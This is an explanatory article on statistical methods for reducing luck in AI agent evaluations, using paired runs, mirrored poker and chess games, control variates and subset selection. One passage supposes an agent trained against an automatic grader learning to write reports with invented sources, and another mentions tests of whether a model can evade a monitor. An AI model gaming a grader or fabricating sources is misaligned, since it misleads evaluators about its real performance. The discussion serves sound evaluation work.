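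Giving both agents the same seed may not give them the same random events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each event uses the next number. Checking whether the vaccine worked uses one number per vaccinated person, so every later event gets a different number than it did in the simulation without the vaccine. Similarly, if agent A makes one more search than agent B, all of A's later tool failures could occur at different points from B's.

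Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "second attempt to refund order 17". The event then gets the same random number whatever the agent did before. *CostBench* (2025) sets its tool prices this way, using the seed, the query and the tool's name.

Some randomness is easy to overlook. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a security benchmark in which a hidden seed determined the order of the tools shown to the agent. For each of seven agents, changing that seed altered between 7 and 59 of 400 verdicts. When the evaluators instead chose the order with a recorded key, changing the hidden seed altered no verdicts.

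A single shared order would have caused a different problem, because the attack success rate depends on the order. Attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time with the tools in alphabetical order and 29.5% with the order reversed, against an average of 38.1% over twelve keys. A tester should therefore give both agents the same random events, but draw new ones for each task or repeat so that the result doesn't apply only to one arbitrary set.

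The randomness in a model's own token choices is much harder to share. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models using the same random numbers tend to pick the same token when their probabilities are similar. With this method, comparing two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for closely related models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

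The method needs access to next-token probabilities, and in its basic form both models must use the same token vocabulary. Few outside evaluators of commercial models have that access. Some providers accept a seed, but *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) notes that this makes sampling only as reproducible as the provider allows. The method is also less promising for long agent runs than for multiple-choice questions, because once two runs take different paths, the same random number no longer applies to the same decision.

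Sharing an environment helps more when the environment causes more of the noise. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) defines the luck share as the fraction of the variance on a given task that the environment's random events explain. When two runs of the same agent share those events, the variance of the difference between them falls by exactly that fraction. For example, if tool failures explain 30% of the run-to-run variance, sharing them reduces the variance of the difference by 30%.

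### Can pairing make a comparison worse?

In *Paired Seed Evaluation* (December 2025), Sharma argued that evaluators of machine-learning simulators should run the alternatives under the same seeds by default. The evidence came from simulating an economy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with a paired analysis, and from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.

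Sharma concludes that pairing is "weakly dominant", meaning it is sometimes better than independent runs and never worse. If the estimated correlation is zero or negative, Sharma advises treating the paired runs as independent and says this remains valid.

Running two agents on the same tasks increases the variance of the difference between their scores when those scores are negatively correlated, because the term −2 Cov(s_A, s_B) is then positive. Suppose that two agents manage a simulated shop, and one does best when demand is high while the other does best when it is low. The gap between their scores varies more if they share the same random demand than if each gets a separate draw. With equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the paired difference is 1.5 times that of a difference between independent runs.

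Treating the runs as independent leaves this extra variance out of the standard error but does not remove it from the comparison. At a correlation of −0.5, a test at the nominal 5% level would give false positives about 11% of the time. The advice causes a milder problem even when the true correlation is zero. The estimated correlation will then be negative in about half of all experiments, and an analyst who switches formulas each time will always report the smaller of the two standard errors.

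The paired standard error is valid whatever the sign of the correlation, so anyone who runs a paired experiment should use it. Ignoring the pairing is a safer mistake when the correlation is positive than when it is negative, because it makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow, but it still loses the precision gained by pairing.

Negative correlations seem to be rare between general-purpose agents on a shared set of tasks. In all 55 *GameEngineBench* comparisons, the two configurations solved more tasks in common than expected if their results were independent. Negative correlations are more likely with shared environment seeds, where the agents' strategies may respond to the same event in opposite ways. A small pilot can check for this, since the correlation can be estimated from the paired results.

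### What breaks a pairing

Pairing cancels only what the agents have in common. If they use different scaffolds or budgets, the paired error is still correct, but it applies to the difference between two complete systems. In *GameEngineBench*, Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, so the 12-point gap cannot be attributed to the models alone. Claude's runs also cost more, averaging $19.56 per task against $2.42 for GPT-5.5, so the comparison does not show which would solve more tasks for the same money.

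If two agents ran on different random subsets of a benchmark, the tester can pair the results on the tasks both agents ran or use the unpaired formula. The paired comparison is misleading if tasks are missing for reasons related to performance, for example because one evaluator discarded runs that timed out. La and colleagues counted timeouts as failures and repeated only runs lost to infrastructure faults or usage limits.

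If a new version of a benchmark changes a task's tests or instructions, old results on that task can't be paired with new ones, even if the task's name stays the same. La and colleagues revised their tests after preliminary runs, then reran every configuration on all 110 tasks.

The most common obstacle is that evaluators publish only total scores. In the worked example, if we knew only that A solved 350 tasks and B solved 330, the number that both solved could be anything from 180 to 330. McNemar's z could then be as low as 1.1, which is weak evidence that A is better, or as high as 4.5, which is strong evidence.

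Publishing the correlation r between the two agents' scores would fill this gap for one pair, since Miller gives the paired error as

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

A leaderboard with one error bar per model cannot provide this, because r differs between pairs of models. Wang therefore asks benchmark maintainers to release per-question results, ideally from several runs. Anyone can then compare a new agent with all the earlier ones without paying to run them again.

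### Single scores

Pairing does not make a single agent's score more precise. In the worked example, A's score of 70% has a standard error of 2.0 points whether or not B ran on the same tasks. So a paired comparison can give strong evidence that a model is better than its predecessor, or than people who attempted the same tasks, but still leave much doubt about whether its success rate is above 70%.

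Reusing random events can even make a single score less precise. If an agent runs G times on a task under the same environment events, and λ is the luck share, Sakib gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative as

G / (1 + (G − 1)λ)

With eight runs and a luck share of 0.3, the result is about 2.6. An evaluator who wants a precise comparison and a precise score should use a new set of events for each of the eight repeats and give both agents the same eight sets.

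## Duplicate dealing in games between agents

When two agents play against each other, cards that help one hurt the other, so a single deal can't give both the same luck the way a shared task can. Duplicate dealing gives both agents the same cards by playing each deal twice, with the agents switching sides the second time.

Duplicate dealing comes from bridge, a card game between two partnerships. In duplicate bridge, the organisers keep each player's cards together after a deal and pass them to another table, where other people play them again. When two teams of four meet, each team has one partnership at each table, and its two partnerships play opposite sides of the deal. A team with the strong cards at one table has the weak cards at the other, so it can gain only by getting better results than the other team from the same cards.

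### One deal, two tables

In heads-up Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players, each player gets two private cards and bets as five shared cards appear in stages. A player who folds gives up the hand and any chips already bet. To compare agents A and B, a tester:

1. shuffles one deck and records its order;
2. deals from it at the first table, with A in seat 1 and B in seat 2;
3. deals the same order at the second table, with the seats exchanged and the same starting chips;
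4. adds up A's winnings from both tables.

Suppose seat 1 gets two aces, seat 2 gets two kings, and the shared cards help neither. At the first table, A holds the aces and wins 40 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). At the second table, B holds the aces, but A loses only 30. Over the two hands, A is 10 big blinds ahead, or 5 per hand. If B had also won 40 with the aces, A's total would have been zero, because the advantage of holding the aces would have cancelled out.

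In general, A's results at the two tables are

X₁ = g + L + e₁

X₂ = g − L + e₂

where g is A's edge over B on this deal, averaged over the two seats, L is the advantage that the deal gives to seat 1, and e₁ and e₂ are the remaining luck at each table. L disappears from the average of X₁ and X₂. The estimate is also unbiased, because the average of g over many deals is A's expected winnings per hand.

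The variance ratio relative to the same number of hands from separate deals is 1/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between A's two results. Duplicate dealing therefore helps when r is negative, which happens when L varies more from deal to deal than g does. The correlation must be negative because the tester adds the two results, whereas a paired comparison subtracts one score from the other and so needs a positive correlation.

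Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, measured how much duplicate dealing reduces variance in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Two programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, played 400,000 deals twice each. The standard deviation was 4.75 small bets for a single hand and 1.64 for the average of a mirrored pair, so the variance was 8.4 times lower. Averaging two hands from separate deals would already have halved the variance. For the same number of hands played, duplicate dealing therefore reduced the variance by a factor of 4.2, which implies a correlation of −0.76 between the two results in a pair.

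PsOpti4 won by 0.112 small bets per hand. Billings and Kan estimate that detecting this lead with 95% confidence would take about 7,260 ordinary hands or 870 mirrored pairs (1,740 hands).

### The luck that remains

Mirroring works only while play at the two tables stays similar. Suppose A folds the kings early, while B plays on with them at the other table and wins a large pot when a third king appears. That king was in the same place in both decks, but it affected only one result. Billings and Kan point to folds as a particular source of this noise, because all the cards after a fold count as ordinary luck.

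Agents also add randomness. A good poker strategy bluffs unpredictably, so an agent may play the same cards differently each time. Even two identical copies of a program would not always tie over a mirrored pair. Language models add further randomness through token sampling.

In some games, players' decisions affect the deal. In stud poker with several players, a fold changes who receives the next card, so the same deck can produce different hands. Two simulations get out of sync in the same way when one of them uses an extra random number.

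### Analysing pairs and preventing memory

The two hands of a pair share a deal, so the tester should treat the pair as one observation, as with repeated runs of one task. For the 1,740 hands in the PsOpti example, treating pairs this way gives a standard error of 0.056 small bets, half of PsOpti4's lead. Treating the hands as independent gives 0.114, as large as the lead, because it ignores the variance reduction from mirroring.

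Players must not remember a deal when they play it again from the other side, because they would know their opponent's cards and the shared cards to come. Billings and Kan conclude that one person can't play both halves of a duplicate match. PBS's *Carnegie Mellon wagers computer can take top poker players* reports that the organisers of a 2015 match against the program Claudico used pairs of professionals and rotated them through an isolation room so that they could not compare cards.

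Programs that learn during a match cause a subtler problem, because the cards they receive can change how they play later. Billings and Kan describe Vexbot, a program that could become wildly aggressive or very passive depending on the hands it had seen. Exchanging the cards gave it different hands to learn from, so its opponent might face quite different versions of Vexbot in the two halves. A language-model agent should start each half with an empty conversation and no access to notes from the other half.

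### The Libratus match

In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. In this game, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the game, played a total of 120,000 hands over 20 days. They shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on their results.

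Carnegie Mellon University, where Libratus was developed, announced the mirroring in advance. Spice (2017) explains in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that the organisers grouped the professionals into two pairs. Within each pair, each player received the cards that Libratus held against the other. One played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room. The 120,000 hands therefore came from about 60,000 deals. The professionals also agreed to play more hands than in 2015, by playing for more days and at two tables at once.

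Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of $100, that is a margin of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives a p-value of 0.0002, also expressed as 99.98% statistical significance. This means that a margin so large would be very unlikely if the sides were equal, not that there is a 99.98% probability that Libratus was better.

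Brown and Sandholm computed the p-value by treating the hands as independent and identically distributed, so their unit of analysis was the hand, not the mirrored pair. Their figures imply a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 225 mbb/hand. The implied standard deviation for a single hand is about 14 big blinds, more than 90 times the margin. If Libratus's results in mirrored hands had a correlation of −0.5, analyzing the pairs would have reduced the standard error to about 28 mbb/hand.

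The players also changed during the match. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the professionals studied Libratus together, and each night a supercomputer repaired the three most important weaknesses they had found. Brown and Sandholm argue that because both sides adapted, treating the hands as independent was "not entirely inappropriate". This is a weak defence, because adaptation means that hands from different days came from different contests. But the overall win is still convincing, because the standard error would have to almost double before the confidence interval included zero.

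The results against individual players are less certain. Libratus beat all four, but Kim lost only $85,649, or about 29 mbb/hand if he played a quarter of the hands. The standard error for one player would be about 79 mbb/hand, so luck could easily account for Kim's loss. McAulay's loss of about 93 mbb/hand could also be due to luck, but Chou's and Les's losses were outside that range. Mirroring does not correct these individual results for luck, because a different person played the other half of each deal.

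### Reversed colours in chess

Chess has no hidden cards or dice, but engines that always start from the usual position may repeat much the same game. Testers therefore use many different openings, some of which favour White or Black. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game, so that each gets the favoured side once. In *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error* (2020), users of a computer-chess forum described this as standard procedure.

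An engine gets 1 point for a win and ½ for a draw, so it can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a game pair. *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, which documents the testing system of the open-source engine Stockfish, calls this the pentanomial model. It describes a "substantial saving of testing resources" from using this model instead of counting wins, draws and losses separately, but does not give a figure there.

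Published test results make it possible to calculate one. NCM, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish against Stockfish 15, lists a run of 4,000 games with 1,628 wins, 437 losses and 1,935 draws. The 2,000 game pairs came out as follows:

| Points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 0 | 62 | 699 | 1,225 | 14 |

The variance of the average score is 2.7 times lower when calculated from these pairs than when the games are treated as independent. The new version scored 65% of the points, a lead of 107 on the Elo scale, which converts expected scores into rating differences. NCM reports a 95% margin of error of ±4.7 Elo points, calculated from the pairs. Treating the games as independent would give ±7.7. Three other runs in the same list also have a variance ratio of about 2.7.

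How much pairing reduces variance depends on the openings. *Error margins via resampling (jackknifing)*, a forum post by Laskos, found that analysing games in pairs reduced the variance by only 10% to 15% with balanced openings, but by a factor of 2 to 2.5 with unbalanced ones. A balanced opening gives neither side much advantage, so pairing has little luck to cancel. If an opening strongly favours White, two equal engines will tend to win one game each, and analysing them as a pair correctly treats this as a tie.

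An opening can also be too unbalanced. One contributor to the 2020 forum discussion objected that a strong engine and a weak one may finish level from a bad opening, when the strong engine would easily have won from a better position. Reversing the colours removes the bias towards one side but doesn't fix this problem.

Counting pairs as won or lost also changes the quantity being estimated. In the NCM run, the new version won 3.7 times as many games as it lost, but 20 times as many pairs as it lost. NCM converts these results into a lead of 107 Elo points by games and 235 by pairs. Stockfish announced that version 17.1 won nearly twice as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor, which corresponded to a gain of at most 20 Elo points. A tester can use pairs to calculate the error bar and still report the average score per game.

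### Contests between language models

Poker between language models is expensive enough for this saving to matter. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites inference costs of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for one system that plays no-limit hold'em, or $7,000 to $30,000 for 100,000 hands. A fourfold saving, as in limit hold'em, would buy the same precision for a quarter of the money, though the saving may differ in no-limit.

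Softmax uses duplicate dealing in OS Poker, a ladder of poker games for AI agents. Hands 2k and 2k + 1 use the same shuffle, but the players rotate by half the table between them. Everyone starts each hand with the same number of chips. For each decision, the server sends Claude the agent's prompt, its private cards and the public state of the table. This input doesn't include earlier hands, so the model has no record of the first hand when it plays the same deal from another seat.

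The half-table rotation gives every player each set of cards only when there are two players. OS Poker also has a six-player game, in which each player swaps cards with the player opposite. If both have poor cards, neither benefits from the swap. If the luck of the deal is spread symmetrically over the six seats, the swap removes only a fifth of the variance caused by that luck. Removing all of it would take six hands, with each player holding each set of cards once.

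Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a heads-up no-limit hold'em benchmark on Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, but did not say whether it mirrors the deals to reduce the effect of luck. Kelly also introduced Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through conversation, and said that models must succeed in both roles. Playing both roles balances the comparison, but it cancels less luck than replaying a game with the same setup and the roles exchanged.

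### Which tests have sides to exchange

Negotiation is well suited to duplicate dealing. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and a seller values it at $60. Agent A buys it for $75, so A gains $25 and agent B gains $15. In the mirrored session, A is the seller and accepts $70, so A gains $10 and B gains $30. A did better in the first session, but B is ahead overall, by $45 to $35. Because the agents can fail to agree, the tester should report each agent's total as well as the gap between them.

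In a debate, the agents can swap sides and argue the same question again, which cancels the advantage of having the easier case. If the judge tends to favour whoever speaks first, the tester also needs to swap the speaking order. Using every combination of side and order takes four debates per question.

Testers can mirror a contest between attack and defence by having each agent attack the other on the same computer system. If agent A breaks into six of ten systems defended by agent B, and B breaks into four of the same ten defended by A, A has the better combined result. But A may be a stronger attacker, a stronger defender or both. To separate these skills, testers need to run each agent in each role against a common opponent.

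Most agent benchmarks have no sides to exchange. An agent that fixes a bug or fills in a web form can't swap roles with its environment, so the suitable method is a paired comparison on the same tasks. The same applies when a safety test measures whether a model can evade a particular monitor, because making the model act as the monitor would test a different ability.

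## Control variates built from cheap measurements

A tester can remove some of the luck from an agent's score with a second, cheaper measurement, called a control variate. This works for tasks without an opponent, such as fixing software bugs, and it makes the agent's own score more precise, which pairing it with another agent does not. Suppose people grade a sample of an agent's research reports, and a language model grades all of them. If the model passes a larger share of the sampled reports than of the rest, the sampled reports were probably better than average, and the tester should lower the human pass rate a little.

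### Subtracting the luck

Let s be the score on a run, w the cheap measurement on the same run, and μ the mean of w. The adjusted score is

s* = s − c(w − μ)

where c is a number that the tester chooses. Because w − μ averages zero, s* has the same mean as s for any fixed c. Its variance is

Var(s*) = Var(s) − 2c Cov(s, w) + c² Var(w)

This is smallest when

c = Cov(s, w) / Var(w)

which is the slope of the line that best predicts s from w. Substituting this value gives

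Var(s*) = (1 − ρ²) Var(s)

where ρ is the correlation between s and w. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the sample, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%, or about four fifths. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

Companies that run experiments on their websites use the same adjustment, which they call CUPED. Their control variate is data from before the experiment (*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, 2026).

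### Estimating the mean

Benchmark testers seldom know μ, but they can estimate it from many cheap measurements. They might run an automatic grader on every output and have people grade a few of them, or run many simulations alongside a few real tests. They might also use an earlier model's results, which already exist for every task.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*, derived the effect of having to estimate μ. With n runs that have both measurements and k more that have only the cheap one, the share of the variance that remains is

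1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

| Correlation (ρ) | k = n | k = 4n | k = 9n | Mean known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 35% | 27% | 19% |

*Variance that remains, as a percentage of the variance without a control variate.*

Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 reports and the automatic grader passes 72% of them. People grade a random 100, with these results:

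| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Human fails | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The covariance is 0.57 − 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.162, and the variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, so the best c is about 0.74. The grader passed 68% of the sample against 72% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly unlucky. The adjusted estimate is

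60 − 0.74 × (68 − 72) = 63%

The correlation is 0.71, and the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 3.6. The 100 human grades are now worth about 183.

The cheap measurements also cost something. If each costs a fraction q of an expensive one, the theory of two-phase sampling gives the best possible variance for a fixed budget, relative to spending it all on expensive measurements:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√q)²

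At a correlation of 0.9, the saving is 72% if q is 1% and 48% if q is 10%. At a correlation of 0.5, the saving is 16% if q is 1%, and the method saves nothing once q exceeds about 7%.

An automatic grader also needs outputs to grade, and long agent runs are expensive. If automatic and human grades have a correlation of 0.7, and a run costs at least as much as human grading of its output, the best plan is to have people grade every output.

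### Why a biased grader can give an unbiased estimate

The automatic grader in the example passes too many reports, 72% compared with the adjusted estimate of 63%. This does not bias the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the grader's pass rate on the sample and its pass rate overall. With a random sample, the grader's bias is the same on average in both rates, so it cancels.

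Prediction-powered inference, a framework that statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. In its basic form, the estimate is

(mean of w on the outputs without human grades) + (mean of s − w on the outputs with them)

The second term estimates the grader's bias and removes it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain that this basic form can have a higher variance than human grades alone if the grader is poor. Choosing the weight on the grader's verdicts, just as a tester chooses c, fixes this. For pass/fail grades, they prove that no other unbiased method using the same random samples has a lower variance than the version with the best weight. In the example, the basic form has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the best c.

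The variance reduction depends on the correlation between the grader's scores and human scores, which can be low even when the two usually agree. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and a grader passes a random 95% of its outputs. The grader is unbiased and correct 90.5% of the time, but it doesn't reduce variance because its scores are uncorrelated with whether the agent succeeded.

Dorner and colleagues also found a limit that matters for the newest models. If the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the grader can at most halve the number of human grades needed. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, the reduction exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. They note that larger reductions are possible where checking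 an answer is much easier than producing it.

The tester must estimate the grader's bias separately for each model. Llama-3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the answer key badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models. A stronger model loses points under such a key whenever it is right and the grader is wrong.

### Savings with automatic graders

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measures how many human judgments this method saves when estimating how often people prefer one model's response to another's. It uses about 33,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 3,360 from MT-Bench. The automatic graders were GPT-4 and three smaller reward models, which are trained to score responses.

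| Automatic grader | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

*Human judgments saved, averaged over pairs of models with at least 100 judgments.*

The best saving without fine-tuning, 12.2%, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35. Fine-tuning on human preferences about other models raised the saving to as much as 24.8%. The fine-tuning data excluded the model being evaluated, so a developer could use the same approach for a new model.

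Zhou and colleagues checked the formula by repeating each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data. The error of the adjusted estimates fell almost exactly as predicted from ρ² and approached zero as the number of human judgments grew. Estimates from GPT-4's verdicts alone had a large error that more data could not remove. A tester can therefore use a small pilot to estimate ρ² and decide whether the grader is worth using.

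### Simulators beside real tests

Luo and colleagues obtained much larger savings with self-driving cars. Using a simulator that reconstructs recorded road scenes, they paired each real drive with a simulation of the same scene under the same driving software. For intersections, they had 138 paired tests and 781 extra simulations. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

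The simulated and real results were correlated above 0.9. For the distance to other vehicles at intersections, the control variate reduced the estimated variance by 82.9%, so the 138 real tests were as informative as 807 without simulation. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced it by only 85%, because 781 simulations leave some uncertainty about the simulated mean. On curved roads, with 75 paired tests and 423 extra simulations, the reductions were 69.5% and 74.3% for the two measures.

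The same method reduced variance by only 0.3% for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real tests and in simulation, and the correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07.

They then trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs. By their formula, the estimate would then need 145 pairs to match the precision of 200 real tests. With the 50 training pairs, the total is 195, only five fewer than 200. Training on other data leaves all the pairs for the estimate. In a separate driving experiment, a function trained only on other types of scene still improved the correlation.

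For software agents, a tester could pair runs on a live website with runs on a simulated copy. How much this would reduce variance depends on how closely results on the copy predict success on the real site, so we can't infer it from the driving result.

### Using an earlier model's results

An earlier model's results are a convenient control variate because the tester already knows that model's mean score on the full benchmark. The tester runs the new agent on a random subset of tasks and checks whether the earlier model scored higher or lower on that subset than on the full benchmark. With c = 1, the estimate is the earlier model's full-benchmark score plus the average paired difference (new minus earlier) on the subset.

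In the earlier example with 500 shared tasks, agents A and B's results had a correlation of 0.64. If B had already run on every task, using its results would cut the variance by about 40% when estimating A's score from a random subset. But if A also runs on all 500 tasks, the subset is the whole benchmark and the correction is zero. Old results can therefore reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a score on a fixed benchmark, but they cannot make a full benchmark score a more precise estimate of performance on a wider population of tasks.

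Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this approach on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. For each new model, they used its results on 50 random questions to learn how to predict its answers from those of earlier models, then used the predictions as a control variate. When the earlier and new models were of similar ability, the average error fell by 30%, about as much as from doubling the number of questions. When the new models were stronger, it fell by only 13%, because the earlier models' answers were less predictive of theirs.

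### When the guarantee fails

Cancelling the grader's bias depends on choosing outputs for human grading at random. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 reports, people had checked only reports that the grader passed. They would have agreed with 84% of those passes, so basic prediction-powered inference would have subtracted 16 points from 72% and given 56%, instead of about 63%. The estimate would be too low because the sample contains no good reports that the grader failed. Testers can have people grade doubtful outputs more often if they select outputs with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

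Fitting c on very few labels is also risky. If the same labels determine both c and the estimate, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Zhou and colleagues found this bias negligible in their data, but a small sample can still give a poor value of c. For normally distributed data, fitting c multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3), which adds 14% with ten labels. Fitting five control variates on 20 labels adds 38%. With pass/fail data, a grader may pass all ten labelled outputs, and then c cannot be calculated. Fixing c in advance or estimating it on separate data avoids the bias and the temptation to try several corrections and keep the most flattering one.

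If a developer trains an agent to score well with the grader, the agent may learn to write reports that look thorough to the grader but contain invented sources. Fresh human grades on a random sample of the new agent's outputs would still give an unbiased estimate, although the method would save less human grading if the grader's scores became less correlated with the human grades. The estimate becomes biased if the tester reuses a correction from an older agent. If the grader was 9 points too generous to the old agent and is 25 points too generous to the new one, the corrected score will be 16 points too high. The method also doesn't help if the same tricks fool the human graders, because it treats their grades as the truth.

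### Choosing tasks by difficulty

Stratified sampling prevents some of the luck that a control variate would otherwise have to remove. The tester divides the tasks into groups of similar expected difficulty and draws a fixed number at random from each. Suppose that an agent solves 90% of the tasks in one half of a large population and 30% in the other. A simple random sample has a variance of 0.24 per task. Drawing equally from each half leaves only the average variance within the halves:

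(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 2 = 0.15

This reduces the variance by 37.5%, the same as a control variate that records which half each task came from. Drawing more tasks from the group with more variable results, known as Neyman allocation, would cut the remaining variance by 4% here. If the tester misjudges the difficulty of some tasks, the reduction shrinks, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as each group has the correct weight.

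Active selection uses earlier results to decide what to run next. It can be very good at finding failures, which is a different goal from estimating how common they are. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 safety-test prompts. They then predicted which of the prompts with no unsafe response would produce one in a separate set of 150 responses. Of the 10% they ranked riskiest, 40.8% did, compared with 16.0% of all prompts that had no unsafe response in the first five.

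Treating the riskiest tenth of prompts as a random sample would greatly overstate the share of prompts that can fail. The extra runs hardly changed the overall rate of unsafe responses, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%. To estimate a rate from active selection, the tester must give every prompt a known, nonzero chance of selection and reweight the results.

Many selection methods use item response theory, a set of models that psychologists developed for human tests. A common version gives the probability of success as

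p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates weak agents from strong ones. The information that a task provides about ability is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when the agent has a 50% chance of success.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applied this idea by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but largely preserved the agents' ranking. Random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking less reliably on most benchmarks, but did equally well on average on Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents.

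Choosing the most informative tasks can also make a subset less representative. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that this tends to pick very hard, similar tasks and gives worse estimates of the full score. To avoid this, it chooses the most informative tasks within each of several difficulty groups.

### Why old subsets mislead for new models

A task that every older model failed doesn't distinguish between them, so a method that uses those models' results to choose a subset of tasks will tend to drop it. But a stronger model may differ from its predecessors mainly by solving such tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, including 40 that no older model solved. If a new model solves 20 of those, it gains 20 points on the full benchmark, but a subset that excludes all 40 provides no direct evidence of this gain. Medium-difficulty tasks can also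 become so easy that the new model solves them all.

Zhang and colleagues tuned prediction methods on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The method that had done best when the test models were similar to the tuning models searched 10,000 random subsets of 50 questions for the one that best predicted the full score. On the stronger models, its average error was 12.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average of 50 random questions. With 200 questions, its error only fell to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

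Switching to a new scaffold makes predicted scores less accurate but changes predicted rankings little. When Ndzomga tested agents built on a scaffold not used in the selection, the best methods had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.95 when the selection left out only the tested agent. The share of the variation in full scores that they could predict fell from 0.90 to 0.65. Ndzomga advises against using these subsets for claims about absolute capability and recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in ability.

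A random subset is still a safer choice for estimating a new model's score, and using earlier models' results as a control variate can improve the estimate. In the test on stronger models, this combination beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

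## Luck-adjusted scores in poker

Poker suits control variates unusually well because the tester knows the exact probability of every card and doesn't need extra data to estimate any mean. The tester can calculate how much a card helped a player, compared with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtract that luck from the result. AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, does this for the cards and for some of the players' random choices. It builds on several simpler methods, mostly from the University of Alberta.

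### Correcting for the cards

These methods need a value function, which estimates a player's expected final payoff from any point in the game. For each card dealt, the tester adjusts the player's result by adding the value estimated just before the card and subtracting the value estimated just after it. This lowers the score for a lucky card and raises it for an unlucky one.

Billings and Kan work through a hand of limit hold'em. Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs, Betty holds the seven and six of hearts, and the table shows a king, a five, a three and a ten. Each player has put in 7 small bets (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds). One card is still to come, from the 44 that remain. Betty wins only if it is one of the four 4s, which would complete her straight. Ignoring any further betting, Alfred's expected value is

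(40 × 7 − 4 × 7) / 44 = +5.73

The last card is the 4 of hearts, and Alfred's value falls to −7. He bets again without knowing this, and loses 11 small bets in all. The correction for the last card is 5.73 − (−7) = +12.73, which turns his −11 into +1.73. A harmless card would have given a correction of 5.73 − 7 = −1.27. Harmless cards are ten times as common as 4s, but the correction for a 4 is ten times as large, so the corrections average zero.

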